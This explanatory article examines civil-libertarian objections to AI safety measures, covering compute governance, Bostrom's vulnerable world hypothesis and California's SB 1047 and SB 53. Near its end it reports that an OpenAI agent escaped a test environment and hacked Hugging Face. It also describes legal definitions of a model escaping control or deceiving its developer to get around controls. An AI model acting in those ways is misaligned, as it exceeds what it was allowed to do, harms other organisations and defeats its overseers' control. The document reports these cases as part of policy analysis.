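# Civil-libertarian objections that AI safety proposals lead to surveillance and centralized control

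## The objection and the terms needed to test it

Civil-libertarian objections to AI safety proposals are arguments that measures meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would take away people's privacy or their freedom to use computers. The feared catastrophes include AI-designed pathogens, large cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. Researchers and governments have proposed many measures to prevent them, from safety reports by AI companies to chips that can switch themselves off. Civil libertarians of any party give great weight to protecting individuals from surveillance, censorship and arbitrary power. Many suspect that these safety measures need a system of surveillance to work, or that they let a few governments and companies decide who may use computers. Whether this suspicion is right depends a good deal on the measure.

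### Surveillance and control are separate complaints

The complaint about surveillance is that if the danger is someone, somewhere, building or misusing a powerful model, enforcement requires finding out who is doing what on which computer. The complaint about control is that if only approved companies may build or release powerful models, those companies and the officials who approve them gain power over everybody else. Jeremy Howard (2023) made both complaints in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, and people often run them together, but a proposal can easily raise one without the other.

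A know-your-customer check, for example, requires a seller to establish and record who a customer is, as banks must. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to write such a rule for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. The rule was to cover foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model. Such a check creates a file on the customer, but as long as the seller only keeps the file, the customer still gets the computing power and nobody gains a veto.

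A government order can cut people off from AI models without anyone monitoring them. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Secretary sent the AI company Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from its two newest models. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) recounts that Anthropic responded by blocking everyone, including Americans. No official had to read any user's messages. The episode also suggests that the complaints about surveillance and centralized control can conflict, since a nationality check on every user might have let Americans keep their access but would have made all of them identify themselves.

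### How a frontier model is made, and where a rule can take hold

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, chips run enormous amounts of text or other data through the model, which typically predicts the next word, and adjust the numbers to make its predictions slightly better. Engineers then refine the model with smaller rounds of training. After training, the company runs the model, usually in many copies at once, and each copy uses the resulting numbers to answer users' requests.

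Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, while a single copy of the finished model runs on comparatively little hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that rules on use alone cannot prevent the worst harms, because nobody can reliably find every computer running a copy. This is an argument for regulating the builders. The researchers also call regulating every use both infeasible and undesirable.

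A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Few organisations build them. Matthew Guariglia, testifying for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, told a House subcommittee that five American companies were at the frontier in June 2026 (Guariglia, 2026, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*). A frontier model may fall behind within a couple of months.

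Most frontier models are closed. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can see what users type and can shut any of them out. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machine. The company can't read a local user's prompts or revoke a downloaded copy, which matters both to the complaints about surveillance and centralized control and to safety. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of such models, accepts that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse after release.

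A regulator can step in at four points along this chain:

- **Chips.** A government can restrict who buys AI chips, or require makers to build controls into them.
- **Data centres.** It can require the companies that house the chips, and rent them out, to report large customers or large jobs.
- **Developers.** It can require the companies that build models to test them, publish safety plans or ask permission before release.
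- **Users.** It can require people to identify themselves, or have someone inspect what they ask a model to do.

Much of the safety literature concentrates on chips and data centres, an approach called compute governance. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and regulators like it because it is physical. Data and algorithms are easy to copy once they are public, but a chip sits in one place, draws power, and can serve only one job at a time, so whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed. Very few firms make them. Sastry and colleagues report that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of those chips, and Nvidia designs more than 90% of the graphics chips that go into data centres.

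Civil libertarians might be expected to welcome another attraction of regulating compute: governments can count chips without monitoring researchers. AI also depends on skilled people, but Sastry and colleagues say that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far a government may control them. They estimate that AI chips for data centres were about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, so a rule confined to those chips would leave phones, laptops and nearly everything else unaffected.

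An inspector can learn little about what chips are doing by counting them. A satellite photograph can reveal a data centre, but to learn whether customers are training a frontier model or forecasting the weather, the inspector needs the operator to monitor and report how they use the machines. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this raises privacy concerns. How serious those concerns are depends largely on how detailed the reports have to be. Cloud companies already log, for billing, how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and they can do this without opening the customer's files.

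### Why thresholds matter, and why they move

Lawmakers usually decide who a compute rule covers by setting a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations above which the rule applies. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Biden's order required developers to report models above 10^26. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the figure is still useful for comparison.

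Renting enough computing for 10^26 operations is far beyond any individual's means, so no student or small start-up would fall under a rule with that threshold by accident. Sastry and colleagues put the cost in early 2024 at no less than $100 million, and their own inputs imply more. They assume a chip that performs 990 trillion operations a second at its peak, runs at 30% of that in practice and rents for $5.60 an hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations take about 94 million chip-hours and cost about $520 million.

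A compute threshold changes over time, or should. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reports that the computation used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months since 2010. The European threshold covered three or four models at the time. If it is left unchanged, it will cover more developers as training runs grow, even though no legislator has voted to widen it.

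Every year engineers need fewer computing operations to reach a given level of ability, and a dollar buys more of them. How a regulator should respond depends on what it fears. If the worry is whichever model is the most capable this year, the threshold can rise with the frontier and continue to cover the same few companies. If the worry is a fixed ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, the threshold has to fall, and it will reach smaller companies, then universities, and perhaps eventually people's own computers. The argument over whether narrow rules stay narrow centers on this expansion. Biden's order already had a second threshold for models trained on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that the thresholds in force rely on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent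 technical means of checking them. A government that came to distrust those figures would have a reason to monitor developers more closely.

### Who objects, and why

The objectors want different things. EFF gets most of its money from more than 30,000 members and less than 5% from corporate sponsors, and its main concern is the state. Guariglia told Congress that the cost of following people used to protect them, and that AI removes that cost by assembling scattered records into an intimate portrait of a person. By that reasoning, any new file of customers or prompts is more dangerous than it would have been twenty years ago, whatever its purpose. In comments on the federal AI action plan, EFF also warned against entrenching the biggest companies through licensing, which would require official permission to build or release a model. But in its response to the June 2026 order, it accepted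 that real cybersecurity risks may ultimately justify limited rules, provided they are rational and evenhanded.

Human-rights groups have a more immediate stake. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein (2026) draws on his work with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains dissidents to use AI. An activist who plans a protest with a closed model leaves a record on a company's server, and a government can ask for it. Running a model on her own laptop leaves no such record.

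Libertarian institutes worry mainly about official discretion. Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute predicts in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* that officials who vet models before release will favour established firms and punish companies they dislike. Yet Londoño, like Frazier, asks Congress for a statute with published criteria and limits on the regulator, so both object to power without rules rather than to all rules.

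Open-source developers want access to the models so they can study and modify them, and some powerful companies support them. By August 3, 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the open-weights letter, including Mozilla, the non-profit browser maker, and Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI signed although they offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not sign. The letter's case against leaving AI to "a few providers" may well be sound, but many of its signatories stand to earn money if it succeeds.

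Technology investors who raise this objection also have an interest in avoiding regulation. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants lawmakers to punish harmful uses of AI and leave development alone, because compliance costs burden the start-ups it funds, though it accepts a national transparency standard for models. The investor Peter Thiel has gone further, saying in lectures reported by Reason (2025) that AI-risk writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom argue for world government to stop science. Thiel also imagines a tyrant who speaks of safety and builds global regulation, and Fortune (2026) suggests that this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel.

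A camp's interest in the outcome does not refute its argument, but it helps explain which remedy the camp prefers, and the remedies conflict. The proposal to "regulate use, not development" applies the law to users instead of developers. This requires no new monitoring when police investigate a fraud after it has happened. But preventing a catastrophe requires someone to detect the dangerous use in time, and privacy advocates have more reason to fear that monitoring than a safety test inside a large company.

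Some of the people who designed compute governance share the worry. Heim and colleagues warn that intrusive versions "risk infringing on civil liberties, propping up the powerful, and entrenching authoritarian regimes", and they recommend excluding small-scale computing. Sastry and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at OpenAI, cite Howard's essay when they discuss the dangers of centralised control. So the disagreement is more about whether limits written into a rule at the start will hold than about whether the danger exists.

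### Four questions and three levels

Four questions show how far the objection applies to a particular proposal.

1. **Who is observed?** It may be five companies, every large customer of a cloud provider, or everyone who types into a chatbot.
2. **What is recorded, and who holds it?** A published safety plan, a customer's name and a customer's conversations are very different records. A file in a company's billing department is also different from one in a police database.
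3. **Who can cut off use?** The answer may be a court, an official acting alone, a company or a device inside the chip. Libertarians have a precedent in mind here: *AI Alignment and Future Threats*, an essay first published in *Discourse* magazine, recalls that Canadian officials shut down demonstrators' bank accounts without a court order.
4. **Must the rule widen over time to stay effective?** A rule that works only if it eventually reaches home computers deserves judgement as a rule about home computers.

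The proposals fall into three levels. A developer-level rule imposes duties and inspections only on companies that build large models. A customer-level rule requires people or organisations that buy chips, rent computing or use a model to identify themselves. Content-level monitoring goes furthest, because it involves inspecting what a person types into a model or computes with it.

A law can affect people it does not directly regulate. A statute that applies only to developers may still penalise them for harm done by users, which gives companies a strong reason to read what their users write. A ban on releasing open weights would also bind only developers, but it would push people who now run such models at home towards servers where a company can read what they write.

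## Bostrom's vulnerable world argument and universal surveillance

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, makes the fullest case for universal surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what a civilization would have to do if one of its own inventions made mass destruction easy. Peter Thiel accuses Bostrom, among other writers, of wanting a world government to stop science. Bostrom does give a reason for much stronger global government, but he thinks a general halt to invention would itself be a catastrophe, and he describes policing and government that would let research continue safely.

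### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom alters the history of nuclear weapons to show what a black ball might be like. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. If the government banned nuclear physics, the students it shut out would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. People would also hide some glass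 and batteries if the government tried to confiscate them. Even in his optimistic version, Bostrom expects that many cities would be lost and that states would turn to paid informants, raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

He traces the danger to what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", meaning the way the world is organised now. It has three parts:

- States cannot watch people closely enough, or step in fast enough, to make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
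- States have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have very varied motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, preventive policing and global governance are limited, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true,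 but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by who does the damage and why.

| Type | Who does the damage, and why | Bostrom's example | What watching individuals would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A few people with destructive motives, because mass destruction has become easy | "Easy nukes" | Possibly the only protection |
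| Type-2a | States or other powerful actors, because they gain from a destructive act | "Safe first strike" | Little, and it may make matters worse |
| Type-2b | A great many people, each doing slight damage for ordinary reasons | "Worse global warming" | Usually little |
| Type-0 | Nobody on purpose, because the technology has a hidden risk | "Surprising strangelets" | Nothing obvious |

A Type-1 technology can be harder to use if it is more destructive. If each bomb destroys one city, the bombs must be very easy to make for the technology to count as Type-1, because hundreds of people would each have to use one. A pathogen that could kill billions in a single release would count even if it took five semi-skilled people a year to make.

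In the "safe first strike" scenario, Cold War submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Neither side can be sure of retaliating, so even ordinary leaders would have a strong reason to attack first. In "worse global warming", the planet heats by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3, although no single polluter does much harm. Strangelets are hypothetical matter that a physics experiment might produce and that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Bostrom thinks this extremely unlikely, but scientists have miscalculated before. In 1954 American weapons designers expected about 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

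Surveillance is central to Type-1 because the gentler remedies fail there. Secrecy only delays the danger, since other people will rediscover the idea. Controls on materials do not help if the materials are already in every house, and punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. Bostrom also doubts that changing people's minds would help much, and estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%.

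That estimate is low because nobody knows how many destructive people a given technology would need for devastation. It might be one, ten or a thousand. Halving the number of destructive people reduces it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.3. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any power of ten across a range of three, the chance of devastation falls by 0.3 divided by 3, or 10 percentage points. If the range is six powers of ten, the chance falls by 5 points. The remaining option is to catch people while they are preparing, and since nobody knows in advance who they are, the police would have to be able to monitor everyone.

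The other types are different. Greenhouse gases, for example, accumulate slowly, so a government can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as an invention that lets criminal organisations grow beyond a state's power to subdue them.

Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help at all with conflicts between states. A government that sees everything its citizens do can still launch a first strike. He points out that the bloodiest wars depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and spreading propaganda. Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that it would worsen the danger on balance unless states also had a reliable way to settle disputes. This concession is useful to civil libertarians because it means the best-known argument for universal surveillance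 gives people no clear reason to accept it as protection against war between states.

### The freedom tag and its price

Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the prison design in which one guard can observe every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can question the wearer over an audio link or send an inspector, a drone or armed police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces.

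The system would have some protections. Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both machines and people would monitor the officers. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of what else such a system could do. But no computing would be private, even for a dissident running an open-weight model on her own laptop, because the tag would film her screen and keyboard. Bostrom notes that the authorities would not need to break any encryption.

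Bostrom writes that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to around 140 dollars per person per year. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total would be roughly 1.08 trillion dollars. World output that year was about 88 trillion dollars at market exchange rates, which makes the share 1.2%. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, output was about 136 trillion dollars and the share is 0.8%. His claim holds only on the second measure, and market rates probably suit imported cameras and chips better. The difference hardly matters to the argument, since a world that believed it faced destruction could afford either share.

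The $140 figure deserves more suspicion than the percentage. Bostrom gives it as an example of what the cost might fall to, with no costing to support it. That amount works out at 1.6 cents an hour to cover the device, video transmission and storage, AI analysis and officers' wages.

Bostrom adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money even if no black ball ever appeared, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. This is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere that the hypothesis supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. The savings come from using the tags for everyday law enforcement, so a finance ministry would have a reason to widen their use from the first day.

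The number of people to be stopped is also a guess, though a reasonable one. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred by any punishment. In a world of just over eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be lost. A country of ten million that refused to take part in the surveillance would contain about ten such people. This helps explain why Bostrom calls it "unacceptable" for even one state to lack adequate controls when a pathogen could kill billions. Such a system would have to cover the whole world to work, and cope with the false alarms from screening billions of innocent people.

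### What Bostrom actually claims

Press reports have often presented the panopticon as Bostrom's proposal. After he spoke at the TED conference in April 2019, Futurism, a technology news site, reported that he considers mass government surveillance necessary to save humanity. It quoted him as saying that continued research will eventually pull out the black ball, but left out the question just before, in which he asked what follows if the urn contains one. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, wrote that he suggested implementing the tags. Both also quoted him telling the audience that mass surveillance and global governance carry "massive risks".

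In the paper, Bostrom says he offers no judgment on the overall balance of arguments. He gives the downsides of surveillance only a paragraph, because he says people already know them well. He writes that despots could protect themselves from rebellion, people with unpopular beliefs would have nowhere to hide, and a captured world government might end political progress for good. But he calls the protection that surveillance and global governance would give "a considerable reason in favor" of bringing them about, and says the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

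These statements are consistent. Bostrom claims that in some possible worlds only something like the panopticon would prevent devastation, and that this possibility should make everyone somewhat more favourable to surveillance. He does not claim that it should settle the question. Critics who treat the tags as his plan for the world therefore overstate his position. Some of his defenders understate it when they say he merely analyses the idea, because giving people a reason to favour surveillance more is a form of support, even without a final verdict.

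Critics and defenders also disagree about whether surveillance is necessary. Critics say that vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could deal with an engineered pandemic. Defenders answer that if those measures were good enough, the technology would not be a Type-1 vulnerability. They are right, but this makes the claim of necessity almost true by definition. Society would need extreme policing against a danger that nothing else can stop, but the defenders' answer does not show whether such a danger will ever arise.

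Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and keeping it on standby, because a dangerous discovery might give only a few days' or hours' warning, while a reliable panopticon would take years to build. He quotes a warning by Sanchez (2013) that such an architecture would be hard to dismantle and too tempting in the wrong hands, and he calls the risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests technical safeguards, such as a system that works only when several independent bodies agree, but says more study is needed to determine whether they would work in practice. He also expects that a few spectacular disasters would create wide public support for a panopticon.

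Bostrom also writes that, under the hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, which should trouble anyone worried about centralised control. He adds that the means of stabilising the world need not all be fully legitimate. He is describing what would work rather than what he would like, but his argument includes no way to keep the power it requires accountable.

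By 2023 Bostrom was putting more weight on the danger of surveillance itself. In a November interview with UnHerd, a British magazine, he said that a global surveillance dystopia nobody could ever overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe, his term for permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He said that governments had long been able to collect phone calls and messages but had too few analysts to read them. AI, he said, could work out what every citizen thinks of the leader, and a powerful regime might use it to make itself immune to overthrow. His 2019 argument had relied on the same ability to interpret everyone's data to make the panopticon affordable.

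The interview does not retract the paper, which already mentions a "totalitarian nightmare", but it clarifies the comparison that Bostrom had left to others. If permanent tyranny can be about as bad as the disaster that surveillance is supposed to prevent, the size of the disaster is no longer enough to decide whether surveillance is justified. People then have to compare the probability that an invention will devastate civilization unless everyone is watched with the probability that the watching will become permanent tyranny, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

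### Doubts about the danger and the remedy

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the first of those probabilities when Bostrom circulated a draft. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), Hanson writes that he had never seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking, though many people in technology believe they can. He cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by lethality per dollar and found rifles and nuclear bombs roughly equal, since the heaviest weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

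This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the world is already becoming vulnerable. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, which concerns a sudden discovery that might not have been predictable from past figures. The data also predate the AI models that now worry biosecurity researchers, so the question needs to be revisited.

Hanson's complaint about method is stronger. He argues that Bostrom looks for unfamiliar benefits of more government and leaves out the costs because they are familiar, when a fair inquiry would look for unfamiliar costs too. Hanson also cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law" and worries that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, as the policy world did when it responded poorly to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. He wants better methods of governing, so that society can have the benefits with fewer of the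 costs.

Some critics go further and say that faster research would itself offer protection, because defences would then tend to arrive soon after the threats they counter. But deploying a defence takes much longer than inventing it. A vaccine may have to reach billions of people, while an attacker has to succeed only once, in one place. Bostrom prefers to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, and he admits that this fails where attack permanently keeps the advantage over defence.

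The critics are more convincing about the government that would run the tags. A government able to prevent a catastrophe might not choose to, and governments today keep many subsidies they know are harmful. A world state would also have to protect its own position, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, hold back inventions that create rivals and keep the worst weapons for itself. Bostrom mentions that a global authority might retain a nuclear arsenal in case some state tried to break out.

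In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that surveillance could create the people it is supposed to catch. He takes his example from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Creeping surveillance would then produce more people who want to cause destruction, which would justify more surveillance. He concludes that policymakers should make preventing totalitarianism a priority for the sake of safety as well as liberty.

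The mechanism is believable, but a novel and some classic studies of totalitarian ideology cannot show how large the effect is. Even in the novel, Ye's chief ally is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism, not a police state. Bostrom's logarithmic reasoning also weakens Ćirković's argument. If halving the residual removes only 5 or 10% of the risk, doubling it through oppression should add only a similar amount. The vicious circle would have to multiply the residual many times over to defeat the case for surveillance on safety grounds alone. Ćirković himself accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world, and he defends Bostrom against readers who think he wants it regardless of the threat.

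Ćirković would rather have researchers map possible technologies before anyone develops them, as strategy games do with their "tech trees", and find the dangerous branches early. This would have the advantage of monitoring research fields instead of people. But a detailed map of easy ways to destroy cities would be what the apocalyptic residual wants, and Bostrom warns that assessing risks can itself spread dangerous information.

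Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, takes the possibility of a black ball more seriously than Hanson does. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for causing immense destruction. To show that a civilization might not suspect one, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, and once they understood enough chemistry, one of them might set the whole landscape alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, and the example proves nothing about Earth, but it shows why a long record of safety is only limited evidence that no such recipe exists.

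Nielsen proposes an alternative, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even with today's weak policing and global government. He calls it only a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis and expects many positions in between. Both hypotheses could be true, because Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15% of humanity, while Nielsen's is the extinction of civilization. A world in which some invention was bound to kill two billion people and spare the rest could meet both definitions. Doubting that technology will cause extinction is therefore not enough to refute Bostrom's hypothesis.

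Nielsen is extremely reluctant to accept a panopticon and suspects there are alternatives. Still, he asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while leaving people at least as free as they are now. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, including mathematical proof where possible. He is encouraged that most surveillance systems so far have had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know.

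Parts of this are feasible. Cryptographers have found ways for police to compare encrypted lists of the phones near several crime scenes and learn only which numbers appear on all of them. This limits what the police see about everyone else, but they could still decide to search for something different next year, and the fear of turnkey totalitarianism is mostly about that decision. The good record of technology companies is also weak evidence of how a government would behave, because companies like Apple cannot arrest anyone. Nielsen considers it an advantage that surveillance is naturally a monopoly, but civil libertarians see that as a large part of the problem.

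### Which type AI belongs to

How much surveillance AI safety requires depends on which danger is in question. In a note to the 2019 paper, Bostrom places a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under Type-2a. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes bigger risks. Only a few companies and governments can be in that position, and they need large data centres. The remedy is an agreement or law that binds them, with inspections to check that they comply, and it does not require monitoring what the public types into chatbots.

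If the fear is that an AI model will help a lone user design a pathogen, the danger looks like Type-1 and the pressure to watch individuals returns. Nielsen argues that proofs of an AI system's safety help only if good actors build it, and that once bad actors can build their own systems, somebody has to find them. This reasoning leads him to surveillance.

AI could also fit the remaining types. In a Type-2b case, many firms might each hand a few more decisions to machines because it is profitable, until people had lost control of something important. Nielsen's idea of taxing AI companies for the harm they cause would suit this case better than surveillance. In a Type-0 case, careful developers might all wrongly agree that a system was safe, a risk that calls for better testing. In the UnHerd interview, Bostrom hoped that companies would test new models before release for their usefulness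 in making biological weapons or committing cybercrime, which would not require monitoring users.

A danger can also change type. For now, frontier models have few builders, who are easy to find, but falling costs and open weights can give many more people the same abilities. Bostrom describes a similar early period for biotechnology, when only specialists in certain laboratories could misuse a discovery and screening their staff more closely might gain several years. A rule for large developers gains time in the same way. Whether individuals will need to be monitored later depends on what else society does with that time.

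Even then, an AI model in everyone's hands would not by itself reproduce the "easy nukes" scenario, in which the ingredients were household items, because a pathogen still has to be made. Bostrom suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers, checking customers in the biotech supply trade and vetting staff in some laboratories. These measures record the people who order genetic material, a tiny part of the population. Cyberattacks have no comparable bottleneck, since the attacker needs little more than a computer, so the argument for watching ordinary users is harder to avoid in that case. But a cyberattack would have to kill 15% of humanity or halve world output for a decade to reach Bostrom's threshold, and without a threat on that scale his argument does not support a freedom tag.

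## Transparency and safety laws for large AI developers

If the main danger from AI is a race between a few companies, a law can bind those companies without regulating everyone else's computers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws of roughly this kind, which require developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to a public authority. California has also considered going further. A 2024 bill would have required records of the customers of large data centres, and in September 2026 the governor asked for proposals for an AI "kill switch".

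### The bill California rejected in 2024

Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began, according to its digest on Legiplex, a database of legislation.

The bill also regulated companies that built no models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the bill placed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers. Operators of large computing clusters had to run know-your-customer checks on anyone renting enough computing power to train a covered model. They had to obtain the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in. They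 also had to keep records of these checks for seven years, show them to the attorney general on request, and be able to shut down whatever the customer was running.

SB 1047 was therefore partly a customer-level rule, though at that scale it would have affected very few customers. The civil-liberties worry was that once operators had the forms and files, a legislature could later lower the amount of computing that triggers the requirements.

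The shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control, so developers would not have had to disable copies on other people's computers. But they would also have had to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models did not help cause mass casualties or similar harm. Open-source developers feared that companies would respond by withholding their models' weights.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Civil libertarians who welcomed the veto had reason to worry about that argument, because a law that addressed Newsom's objection would cover many more people.

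### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. An analysis for a California Assembly committee calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". It dropped the customer checks, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators to the bill in July 2025 but removed it from the final text.

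California's SB 53 distinguishes AI developers by size. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering such things as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A large frontier developer has to do more:

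- It must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year.
- It must summarise its risk assessments, and any outside evaluators' part in them, when it releases a model.
- It must send the emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

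Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For a company that just meets the revenue test, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that ignores its duties faces no fine under that clause.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. In July, one of the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes claims of public nuisance and deceptive promises about safety, neither of which depends on SB 53. It is unclear whether SB 53 even required OpenAI to report the hack. Under that law, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident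 only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception counts only if it is used against the model's own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Bonta's complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the accusation is right, the state is struggling to find out what happened inside one company, which is far from monitoring the public.

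### Whether SB 53 reaches users

No provision of SB 53 requires developers to identify, log or report users. The incident report form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The form has no field for a name, an account or a conversation.

A user's name could still end up in a report. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, possibly the police, within 24 hours. If a particular user caused the incident, the developer would probably name them. But a suspicious conversation is not an incident in itself, so asking a chatbot how to grow a pathogen does not count unless catastrophic harm follows.

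The safety framework can also affect users, though less obviously. SB 53 lets each company choose its own precautions, then allows the state to fine a large company that fails to follow them. If a large company promises in its framework to scan conversations for attempts to build weapons, the state can fine it for failing to do so. The company can drop the promise, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not require companies to monitor the content of conversations, but it can make voluntary monitoring harder to abandon. It gives companies less reason to watch users than a liability law would, because it penalizes missing documents, false statements and broken promises rather than harm that users do.

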